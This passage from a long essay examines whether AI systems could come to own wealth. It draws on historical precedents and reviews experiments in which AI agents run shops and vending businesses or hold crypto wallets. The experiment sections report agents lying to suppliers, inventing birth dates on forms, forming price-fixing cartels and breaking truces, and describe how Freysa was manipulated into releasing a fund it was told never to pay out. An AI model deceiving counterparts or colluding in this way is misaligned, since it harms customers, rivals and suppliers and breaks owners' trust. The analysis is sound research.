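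*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) found no link between hereditary peers' wealth and farmland prices, and no decline in their wealth until after the First World War. In most years, the average peer left several times the average wealth of the richest 1% of the population. The decline affected the rich in general. The top 1% owned about 70% of British wealth at the start of the twentieth century and less than 20% by the early 1980s. Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40% after the war and later to as much as 80%, though some of the apparent fall in peers' wealth probably reflects tax avoidance.

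Neither study establishes how much landowners lost to industrialists, because both begin about a century after the first factories and mostly leave out land held in family settlements. Governments also gave peerages to rich businessmen, so some peers in 1920 did not come from old landed families. The findings are still evidence against Duvenaud's impression, in his 80,000 Hours interview, that the aristocracy ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. They are weaker evidence against Millidge's view that the old owners will grow richer while their share and their power shrink.

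The comparison with AI is weakest on legal ownership, since industrialists could own their mills and AI systems currently cannot. Loyal AI would also weaken the comparison. One of Millidge's readers likened it to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats had a share of the industrialists working to enrich them equal to their share of the capital.

### Slaves who managed a fund

Roman law offers a closer precedent. A master could let a slave manage a peculium, a fund of money, goods or other slaves. The master owned the fund and whatever the slave earned with it, but the slave ran it day to day. According to Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013), the slave gained some financial independence, and the master could share in a business at lower risk than if he had run it himself.

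The risk was lower because creditors could normally claim no more from the master than the fund was worth. If a slave ran a bakery with a peculium of 1,000 and owed a grain merchant 1,500, the merchant could recover 1,000, plus anything the master had gained from the deal. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve describes how Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave, asked the emperor around AD 222 whether he could sue the owner for more than the peculium. Zwalve points out that the Romans had nothing like modern company law and used devices such as this one to limit their liability.

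Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, who lost most of their earnings above subsistence, but some slaves could save, probably because their masters could not watch them. Silver (2016), in *At the base of Rome's peculium economy*, discusses the view that masters granted slaves a fund, the peculium, to encourage them to work well without supervision, though he doubts that it would have motivated people whom slavers had taken by force. An owner who can retrain an AI system, or record everything it does, has less reason to offer it savings. The precedent fits best if AI systems are hard to monitor and have goals of their own that money would serve.

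*Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) says that most of these businesses stayed small or medium-sized. It suggests that owners had trouble controlling the slave and, when he had several owners, each other. Lenders also held back because they could not see what was happening to the assets. Other historians doubt that slave-run firms of this kind were common and argue that slaves with several owners were often ordinary workers, not managers.

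A few people who started as slaves became extremely rich, most of them close to the Roman emperor. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius who worked in the treasury for Gaul, had sixteen slaves of his own with him when he died. Pallas, a former slave who managed the emperor Claudius's finances, had a fortune of 300 million sesterces, according to the historian Tacitus. Tacitus also reports a belief that Nero had Pallas poisoned because he was living too long and holding on to his money.

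Some slaves used the fund to buy their freedom. Legally, the master already owned the money he accepted as the price, and the slave had to trust him to keep his side of the bargain. From the 160s, a slave could instead have someone else buy him with his own savings, and could then ask an official to enforce the buyer's promise to free him.

Historians are unsure how many slaves managed it. In the 1970s, Géza Alföldy and Keith Hopkins argued that the practice was widespread. Hopkins found more than seventy references to it in Roman legal texts, although he admitted that counting mentions was risky. Critics replied that many slaves had no peculium, and that those who did often needed it for basic necessities.

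In *Peculium, freedom, citizenship*, Roth (2010) argues more narrowly that slaves freed by a living master typically paid for their freedom out of their fund, the peculium. Roth disputes the view, held by most scholars since 1908, that such slaves kept their peculium unless the master expressly took it back. Slaves freed under a will normally kept the fund only if the will gave it to them. In one case, a will freed a slave on condition that he submit his accounts and pay the heirs 100. The emperors Severus and Caracalla ruled that he could keep the rest of his peculium, since the 100 was to come out of it.

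Roman slaves whose masters freed them informally could own property while they lived, but when they died it went to their former masters. Death would not stop an AI system's savings in this way. Its owner also would not need a high price for its freedom. A Roman master had to buy a replacement for a freed slave, but the owner of an AI system could free one copy and keep another, losing only the business that the freed copy took from him.

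### The Church and the mortmain statutes

A medieval abbey owned its land as an institution, so its ownership did not end when an abbot or monk died. The abbot and monks controlled the land, but under Church law they had to keep most of it. Landowners gave abbeys land in return for prayers, and some abbeys bought more. Domesday Book, the survey that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, shows that the Church held about a quarter of England's land by value.

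Lords lost money when land went to an abbey. A lord could collect a payment when a tenant's heir inherited, take the land's income while the heir was a child, and recover the land if there was no heir. An abbey never died, so these occasions never arose. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

Edward I's statute of 1279 forbade anyone to transfer land into mortmain. If someone did, the immediate lord had a year to seize it. If he did nothing, the lord above him had six months, and so on up to the king. Enforcement therefore fell to people who stood to gain from it. The 1290 statute *Quia Emptores* made land easier to sell but repeated the ban on transfers into mortmain.

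The ban soon became a system of licences. The Crown began granting exceptions in 1280, usually after an inquiry into who would lose by the gift, and later charged for them. Donors also used nominees, who took title to the land and passed the income to the abbey. Parliament did not close this gap until 1391, more than a century after the first statute. Franciscan friars had a similar arrangement because their rule forbade them to own anything. In some English towns, the townspeople held title to the land where the friars lived.

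Estimates of the Church's holdings in the early sixteenth century mostly range from a fifth to a third of the land in England, which suggests that its share had not changed much since 1086. Without some limit, even modest gifts would have added up. If the Church had started with a quarter of the land in 1086, never lost any, and received one thousandth of everyone else's remaining land each year, it would have held about 38% by 1279 and 52% by 1536.

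The statutes were only partly responsible for limiting the Church's wealth. Large gifts to monasteries had already become less common before 1279, and later donors often preferred to pay a priest to pray for them instead of endowing an abbey. The Crown also confiscated the English property of many foreign monasteries. The licences probably slowed the Church's purchases by making them more expensive, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no record of how many gifts people would have made without the statutes.

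Henry VIII ended the monasteries' wealth by confiscating their land. Between 1536 and 1540, he closed about 800 religious houses, either under acts of Parliament or by pressing them to surrender. By the time he died in 1547, he had given away or sold more than half of the land. Monks had held much of it for centuries under good title, but that title protected them only as long as the state was willing to enforce it.

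### Kings and the people who governed for them

A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Kulveit that kings had lost their power through violence. After Charles I and James II, the reader wrote, British kings still had some say until Britain lost the American colonies and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Parliament could then ask kings politely for their remaining powers, and they agreed in order to keep their castles and avoid execution. The reader expects something similar with AI, with a violent takeover of some countries followed by the peaceful surrender of others.

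Commenters also offered nonviolent explanations. One suggested that most good writers were commoners, and that some persuaded kings and aristocrats to give up power. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because few of its flatterers were as witty. The same commenter doubted that AI systems could do this as easily, because even if people paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing arguments and entertainment, those systems might be as engaging as the other 99%. Another commenter argued that medieval lords had put up with kings because they needed someone to settle their disputes, a reason that disappeared once kings gathered real power.

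After James II fled in 1688, Parliament made it illegal for the Crown to raise taxes without its consent and kept the army dependent on regular votes of funds. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. In 1760 George III handed the income from the Crown's lands to Parliament in return for £800,000 a year, a fixed sum that did not keep up with public revenue. The reader is therefore right that force decided who controlled taxation, and Kulveit is right that the Crown lost much of its other power without it.

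In the Frankish kingdom, which covered much of what is now France and Germany, the kings' chief ministers held power for decades before one of them took the throne. These ministers, called mayors of the palace, commanded the army and handed out land while the kings reigned in name. In 751 the mayor Pepin obtained the pope's approval, had himself made king and sent the last king of the old dynasty to a monastery. The deposition took little bloodshed because Pepin already commanded the army.

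### Who enforced the limits

| Party | Legal limit | Did it hold? | Who enforced it? | Did the enforcers depend on that party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British landowners | Inheritance tax | Partly, because families avoided some of it | Tax officials | Less after 1911, when the House of Lords lost its veto over taxes |
| Roman slaves | No title to property | Yes, until the master freed them | Masters and courts | Masters relied on their unsupervised work |
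| The English Church | No new land without a licence | Partly, because of licences and nominees | Lords and the Crown | Yes, for officials and fees, but not for soldiers |
| British kings after 1689 | No taxes without Parliament's consent | Yes | Parliament | Little, since it controlled the army's funds |

The limit on kings held well. Parliament gained from enforcing it and could pay for an army without the king's own income. The ban on slaves' property also held in law, but masters who relied on a slave's judgement had reason to let him save and eventually buy his freedom. In that case, dependence led the enforcers to make exceptions but not to lose control. The Crown also made exceptions for the Church and earned fees from them. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when three come from one country.

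The Church is the most useful comparison for a future in which AI systems do much of the government's work. Clergymen staffed most of Edward I's Chancery, the office that issued the mortmain licences, and a bishop, Robert Burnell, headed it when the king made both statutes. The king could still restrict the Church because he did not need monks to fight for him. By the 1530s the Crown did not need clergymen to run the government either, and a layman, Thomas Cromwell, organised the closure of the monasteries. In the future that Christiano describes, AI systems would do much of the work of both the officials and the police.

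## Experiments and deployments in which AI agents earn and spend money

Companies have let AI agents run shops, negotiate prices and hold cryptocurrency. The results help show whether an AI system can earn more than it costs to run, and whether competition between rival systems eliminates that profit or the systems collude to keep it.

### Running a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop was a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included "You are the owner of a vending machine," but this gave it no legal ownership. Claudius lost money, claimed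 to be a man in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' websites and collect money before ordering. Anthropic also made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

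Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive to make it less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic noted, shared many of its blind spots. This supports the worry that a copy of an AI manager would audit it poorly, although these two agents were gullible rather than dishonest.

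People still delivered goods and stacked shelves, and they approved every purchase because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself. They also kept it within the law. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that Congress had banned such contracts in 1958. Claudius offered another employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

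Outsiders found it just as easy to exploit. In December 2025, *Wall Street Journal* journalists tested an agent that started with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has since given agents more autonomy. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions and could pay the company's staff to restock them. In 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude and manages two human employees. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.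 Rent over the full lease comes to $270,000. Without sales, the $100,000 would cover just over 13 months of rent, with nothing left for wages or stock. Luna can spend the money, but Andon Labs, as the leaseholder, would owe the landlord if the shop failed.

### Fifteen businesses in three days

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from late 2026, removed most of the human help. AI models think up their own businesses and try to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. The models could advertise, build websites and start further agents to help them, but they could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours.

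| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen lost money. Together they took in $826 and lost $2,742, so they spent about $4.30 for every dollar of sales, not counting compute. None came close to earning an AI subsistence wage.

Astra ranked first by profit after three days because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served, including an actor who played Santa. Ranking businesses by profit over such a short period rewards agents for doing little.

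Claude sold mostly funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something. Faisal puts the usual rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At that rate and the same prices, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five businesses would have lost a total of about $70 instead of $1,013, not counting compute or the cost of fulfilling the extra orders. New businesses often lose money in their first three days, so the test is weak evidence about whether these could have made a profit by spring. Andon Labs concluded that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

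The agents also encountered forms written for people. Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity", while Gemini twice made up a birth date. The lack of legal personhood therefore slowed the more honest agents, but it is a weak barrier because a cooperative person could complete the forms in a few minutes.

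### A simulated year of vending

Simulations are cheaper than real deployments and allow many more comparisons. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Sales depend on price, season and weather. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

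Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September. With earlier results from the leaderboard, average balances by developer were as follows:

| Developer | Average final balance, older models first |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 $8,018, Opus 4.7 $10,937, Opus 5 $11,182, Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 $7,524, GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619, GPT-6 Astra $15,515, GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
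| xAI | Grok 4.3 $35, Grok 4.5 $3,887, Grok 4.6 $9,047, Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. At the current rate of improvement, models would need almost five more years to match that, but the rate could change.

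Compute was a small part of the cost. Compute fees for a simulated year were $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra. After subtracting fees and the starting money, GPT-6 Sol made about $13,800, more than a hundred times what it cost to run. This does not contradict the competition argument, because nobody else could put a machine on the same pavement and Andon Labs designed the customers.

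Skill at vending may not carry over to harder businesses. Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. The agent has to guess what customers want from cancellations and complaints, and it pays for research weeks before any revenue arrives. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke. A simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the models.

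### How rival agents treated each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. In four games in September 2026, the average balance was $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol (27% lower than when it ran alone), $8,094 for Opus 5.5 (12% lower) and $7,930 for Grok 4.7 (25% lower). Competition among three sellers therefore reduced their balances moderately. Free entry could reduce them much more, but the arena does not let a fourth seller join when the first three are doing well.

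Some agents tried to avoid competing. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often and also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports renewed price-fixing, in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. It also describes Fable 5's plan to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

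Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games in July 2026. The players knew that the others were AI systems but not which models, because they used pseudonyms. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, a major US competition law, and later proposed similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

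Those cartels do not seem to have been very profitable. TechFeed gave July balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, or $17,600 together. In September, when none of the three players colluded, they made about $26,600 together. The models were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but high profits did not require a cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol won in July even though it paid customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5.

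Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it every time. So two models from the same developer, tested two months apart, behaved in opposite ways. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave, and predicting whether AI sellers will collude requires knowing how their developers will train them.

All three September models still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had seen the true figure or had clearly invented the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another wholesaler that its supplier charged $1.00. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Some of this conduct could amount to fraud outside a simulation, so the balances probably overstate what the agents could earn lawfully. The lies also benefited the agents' owner, the vending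 company, because the money went into its account.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own profits and left themselves notes, but they could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, though by less when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more. The agents' notes suggest that they avoided cutting prices partly to prevent a price war.

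The market in the experiment follows a standard formula. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and 100 people might buy. The first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Working out the best price in each situation gives these profits:

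| What happens | Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers compete | $1.47 | $22 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.93 | $34 each |
| One of them undercuts the other | $1.66 and $1.93 | $41 for the cheaper seller, $20 for the other |
| A third seller undercuts two that collude | $1.59 and $1.93 | $34 for the newcomer, $14 for each of the others |

A seller that undercuts the high price gains about $7 once, but loses more than $11 in every later round if its rival responds by competing permanently. Two patient sellers can therefore keep the price high without communicating. American law prohibits agreements to fix prices but generally allows firms to arrive independently at the same high price. Silent collusion is a more serious problem for the competition argument than the cartels in the vending arena because its profits could be lawful.

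In the last row, a newcomer undercuts the two colluding sellers, and each makes $14, less than they made by competing before it arrived. The competition argument depends on such newcomers, but Fish and colleagues' experiment leaves them out because it fixed the number of sellers in each market. Keppo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number and found that adding more competing models broke up the collusion. With similar agents, prices were 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when some had better data. Differences in model size did not help, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices.

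Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that AI sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other. On this evidence, AI sellers can keep a surplus in markets with few sellers, and more easily if they can communicate. They probably can't keep one where anyone can start another copy of the agent. Any surplus belongs to the firms that deploy the agents.

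### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

In the experiments so far, the gains from an agent's good bargaining went to whoever it represented, not to the agent. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, for example to order a meal. It measured what each purchase was worth to the customer, minus the price. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool led them straight to suitable businesses. But the buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, and a fast reply helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer did. The owners of businesses that replied quickly would have profited at the customers' expense.

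In Project Deal, published in 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In some versions of the market, Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the weaker Haiku 4.5 represented the others. The employees represented by Opus got better deals.

This fits the human-ownership argument, since the gains from better bargaining went to the person behind the agent and the agent kept nothing. It also suggests that access to the best models could widen gaps between people. The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. This is less reassuring, because people who cannot tell a weak agent's results from a strong one's may also fail to notice a capable agent that keeps 1% for itself.

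### Agents with cryptocurrency wallets

The best-known AI system with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey created in 2024 to post on social media. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October an anonymous person launched a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on recurring themes in the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, admirers sent some to its wallet, and within weeks the total market value of GOAT exceeded $1 billion.

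Truth Terminal's holdings were worth millions only at the latest trading price, and selling a large number of coins would have pushed that price down, so news reports that called it a millionaire were misleading. Almost none of the money was pay for work. In the identity for wealth, it counts as gifts and the return on them, which would have made a human celebrity just as rich. Truth Terminal's access to the money also depended on people. Ayrey controlled the wallet and could decide what the chatbot posted, and he later set up an organisation to look after its assets.

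Other agents could move money themselves, and outsiders got two of them to give it away. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a prize fund and told it never to pay anyone. People paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to pay, and the fees enlarged the fund. The sender of the 482nd message convinced Freysa that its payment function was for receiving money, and received about $47,000. In March 2025 someone broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and made it send away about $106,000.

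| Agent | Who holds title to the money | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius | The companies behind the shop | People, who approve every purchase |
| Luna | Andon Labs | Luna, with the company's card, and the company |
| The fifteen businesses | Presumably Andon Labs, which supplied the capital | The agents, with debit cards |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey or his organisation | Ayrey |
| Freysa | The developers, until someone won | Freysa, by approving a transfer |
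| AIXBT | Its operators | AIXBT, and anyone with access to its control panel |

AI agents already control money they do not legally own, but the amounts are small and poorly secured. An agent that anyone can persuade to give away its savings will not accumulate much. The thefts also show that a private key does not protect a wallet if someone can trick the agent or get its operators' passwords. More capable agents should be harder to trick.

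Payments between agents are also smaller than the publicity suggests. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars. Its promoters emphasize the number of transactions, but many are for a few cents or less. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk reported a volume of about $28,000 a day, or roughly $10 million a year, and cited an analysis by the data company Artemis, which considered about half the transactions artificial. The real payments show what agents spend, usually from their principals' money, rather than what they earn or keep.

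### Whose goal and whose money

The agents in these tests were instructed to save money. The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 states that the agent's score depends solely on its bank balance after a year. A high score is evidence of ability, but it gives no reason to think the same model would build up savings without being asked. The agent also runs only one machine and cannot open a second or buy shares, so its balance never compounds as wealth does in the growth models.

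The real deployments involve too little money for anyone to bother defending it. Andon Labs staked $15,000 on its fifteen businesses and ended the test after 77 hours. No agent had lawyers, lenders or employees with a reason to object, whereas by 1279 the English Church had all three. Small deployments such as vending machines don't show whether people could still stop an agent that managed billions and paid thousands of salaries.

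Anthropic and Andon Labs also decided what happened to any money left at the end. None of these companies has let an AI system keep its earnings after a run was over, so their experiments can't show what a system would do with earnings of its own.

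## What AI prices and profits show about who earns the returns

Anthropic and Andon Labs could decide who kept the money from their tests. In the wider market, customers, AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers all compete for the money AI earns. If the competition argument is right, the price of AI work should fall towards its running cost. If the human-ownership argument is right too, any remaining surplus should appear as profit at the companies that own scarce chips and models.

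### Why estimates of the price fall disagree

AI developers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate of decline depended heavily on the performance level, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts the range of Epoch AI's estimates at 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

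In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at the research group MIT FutureTech measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, or standard test, at a given score. They found that it fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI (September 2026) put the fall at 13-fold a year. Zhu's own index falls by only about 40% a year.

| What the measure follows | Period | Fall per year |
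|---|---|---|
| Cheapest price per token at a fixed score (Epoch AI, 2025) | From 2023 to 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Cost of running a whole test at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level (Epoch AI, 2026) | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| List price per token of all models on sale, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40%, or 1.7-fold |
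| List price per token of the same model from month to month (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

The figure in the last row is so low because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows individual models doesn't count the improvement. Zhu's main index counts it but averages over every model, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that is good enough. Suppose ten models can do a job for $10 each and an eleventh is released that does it for $1. The cheapest price falls by 90%, and a customer willing to switch saves that much, but the average price falls by only about 8%.

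The rate at which Zhu's index falls also depends on the period. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the comparison. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. The rate also depends on how Zhu measures capability. Dropping six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the distances between them. Across the versions Zhu tried, the annual fall ranges from 29% to 59%.

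Customers ultimately care about the price of a finished task, which can rise even when the price per token falls. Suppose a model that charges $10 per million tokens needs 100,000 tokens to fix a software bug, which costs $1. Its successor charges $5 per million but reasons longer and uses 300,000 tokens, so the same fix costs $1.50. Agents widen the gap between token prices and task prices. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents repeatedly feed the same material into the model, that their token use varies widely from run to run, and that runs with more tokens are not more successful.

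In August 2026, Zhu published a separate result for the price per completed task, then withdrew it in November. Zhu had measured token counts only once, that summer, and applied them to every earlier month. The revised estimates range from a fall of 44% a year to a rise of 120%, and all are too uncertain to rule out a change in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues' figures are better evidence here because they are based on the tokens each model used. They show that the price of reaching any given score fell rapidly, but that running the best models of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

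### How much of the fall is competition

When prices fall, the surplus shrinks as a share of the price only if costs fall by a smaller percentage. If the price of an hour of AI bookkeeping drops from $5.00 to $0.50 while the cost of its compute drops from $4.00 to $0.25, the surplus grows from a fifth of the price to half.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling AI prices. They assume that open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run, sell for little more than the cost of the compute, so their prices track costs. If the prices of closed models fall faster, that suggests their developers are accepting lower margins. Closed models did get cheaper slightly faster, but better algorithms, which cut costs about threefold a year, contributed much more than competition did. However, a closed developer's private efficiency gains would look the same as a shrinking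 margin under this method.

Large price differences remain. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Astra cost about 150 times as much, but that ratio is not a markup, because the comparison does not adjust for quality and Astra probably needs far more compute.

Comparing the cost of AI with the cost of human labour supports the competition argument more strongly. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, and this percentage has not risen as the tasks have become longer. A developer without rivals could charge far more than $30 for work that would otherwise cost $1,000. Even after paying for two attempts and for someone to check them, the customer keeps most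 of the saving.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer can charge more than the cost of compute as long as nobody else offers an equally good model. In their 2026 *Minnesota Law Review* essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a lag of a few months to a year. Both estimates rest on comparisons from around 2024, so they are weak evidence about the current gap. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

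The shorter the lag, the more a developer has to charge to recover its training costs. In the earlier example, a developer that spent $876 million on training needed 10 cents from each of 8.76 billion hours of work. If it normally sells that many hours in a year and an open-weight rival arrives after six months, it has to collect 20 cents an hour instead.

Goldstein and Salib, who also proposed property rights for AI systems, give two reasons why followers can keep up cheaply. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a developer can get close to the best model with much less compute. The falling cost does not help a quick follower much, since waiting six months would save only about 40%. Their main example, DeepSeek's V3, cost just over $5 million to train and far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more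 than $100 million. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and critics point out that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the research behind V3.

Leading AI developers can also make it harder for competitors to catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) says that Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, in which other developers train their systems on its models' output.

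The lead has also changed hands. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly claim the best model at some point in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This shows rivalry among only a few rich companies, whereas the competition argument assumes free entry.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. In symbols,

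C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so AI seems to fit. Goldstein and Salib reply that what matters is the size of the fixed cost relative to the market. They suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 make that comparison look too favourable. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to research and growth. They are probably right, but a company that has to repeat its research for every generation of models has a much larger fixed cost than that of one training run.

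Korinek and his co-author Jai Vipra expect a stronger pull towards concentration. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of their 2024 paper, explains that the compute cost of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Korinek and Vipra also fear that the market could tip, as earlier digital platform markets did, from fierce competition to one or a few survivors earning monopoly profits. This might happen through an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster.

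Goldstein and Salib respond to the platform comparison by arguing that AI companies no longer improve their models mainly with users' data. They now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. That weakens the link between having more users and a better model, but the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI does not need users. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The figure is consistent with such a loop, but it does not show one company getting further ahead, because rivals also use AI to write code.

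Korinek and Vipra found little sign of monopoly in November 2024. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut each other until nobody earns a surplus. People shown answers from the top-ranked and fourth-ranked models preferred the top model's only 57.7% of the time, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Their September 2023 draft had described a market with a single dominant firm.

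Low margins do not rule out later concentration. A company that expects to outlast all its competitors has good reason to sell at a loss now, and its accounts would look much like those of a company that had lost its profits to competition.

A growing market can support more companies. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute spending was about four times as high. In the third quarter, compute spending grew faster than revenue, rising about 77% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%.

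### Where the profit goes

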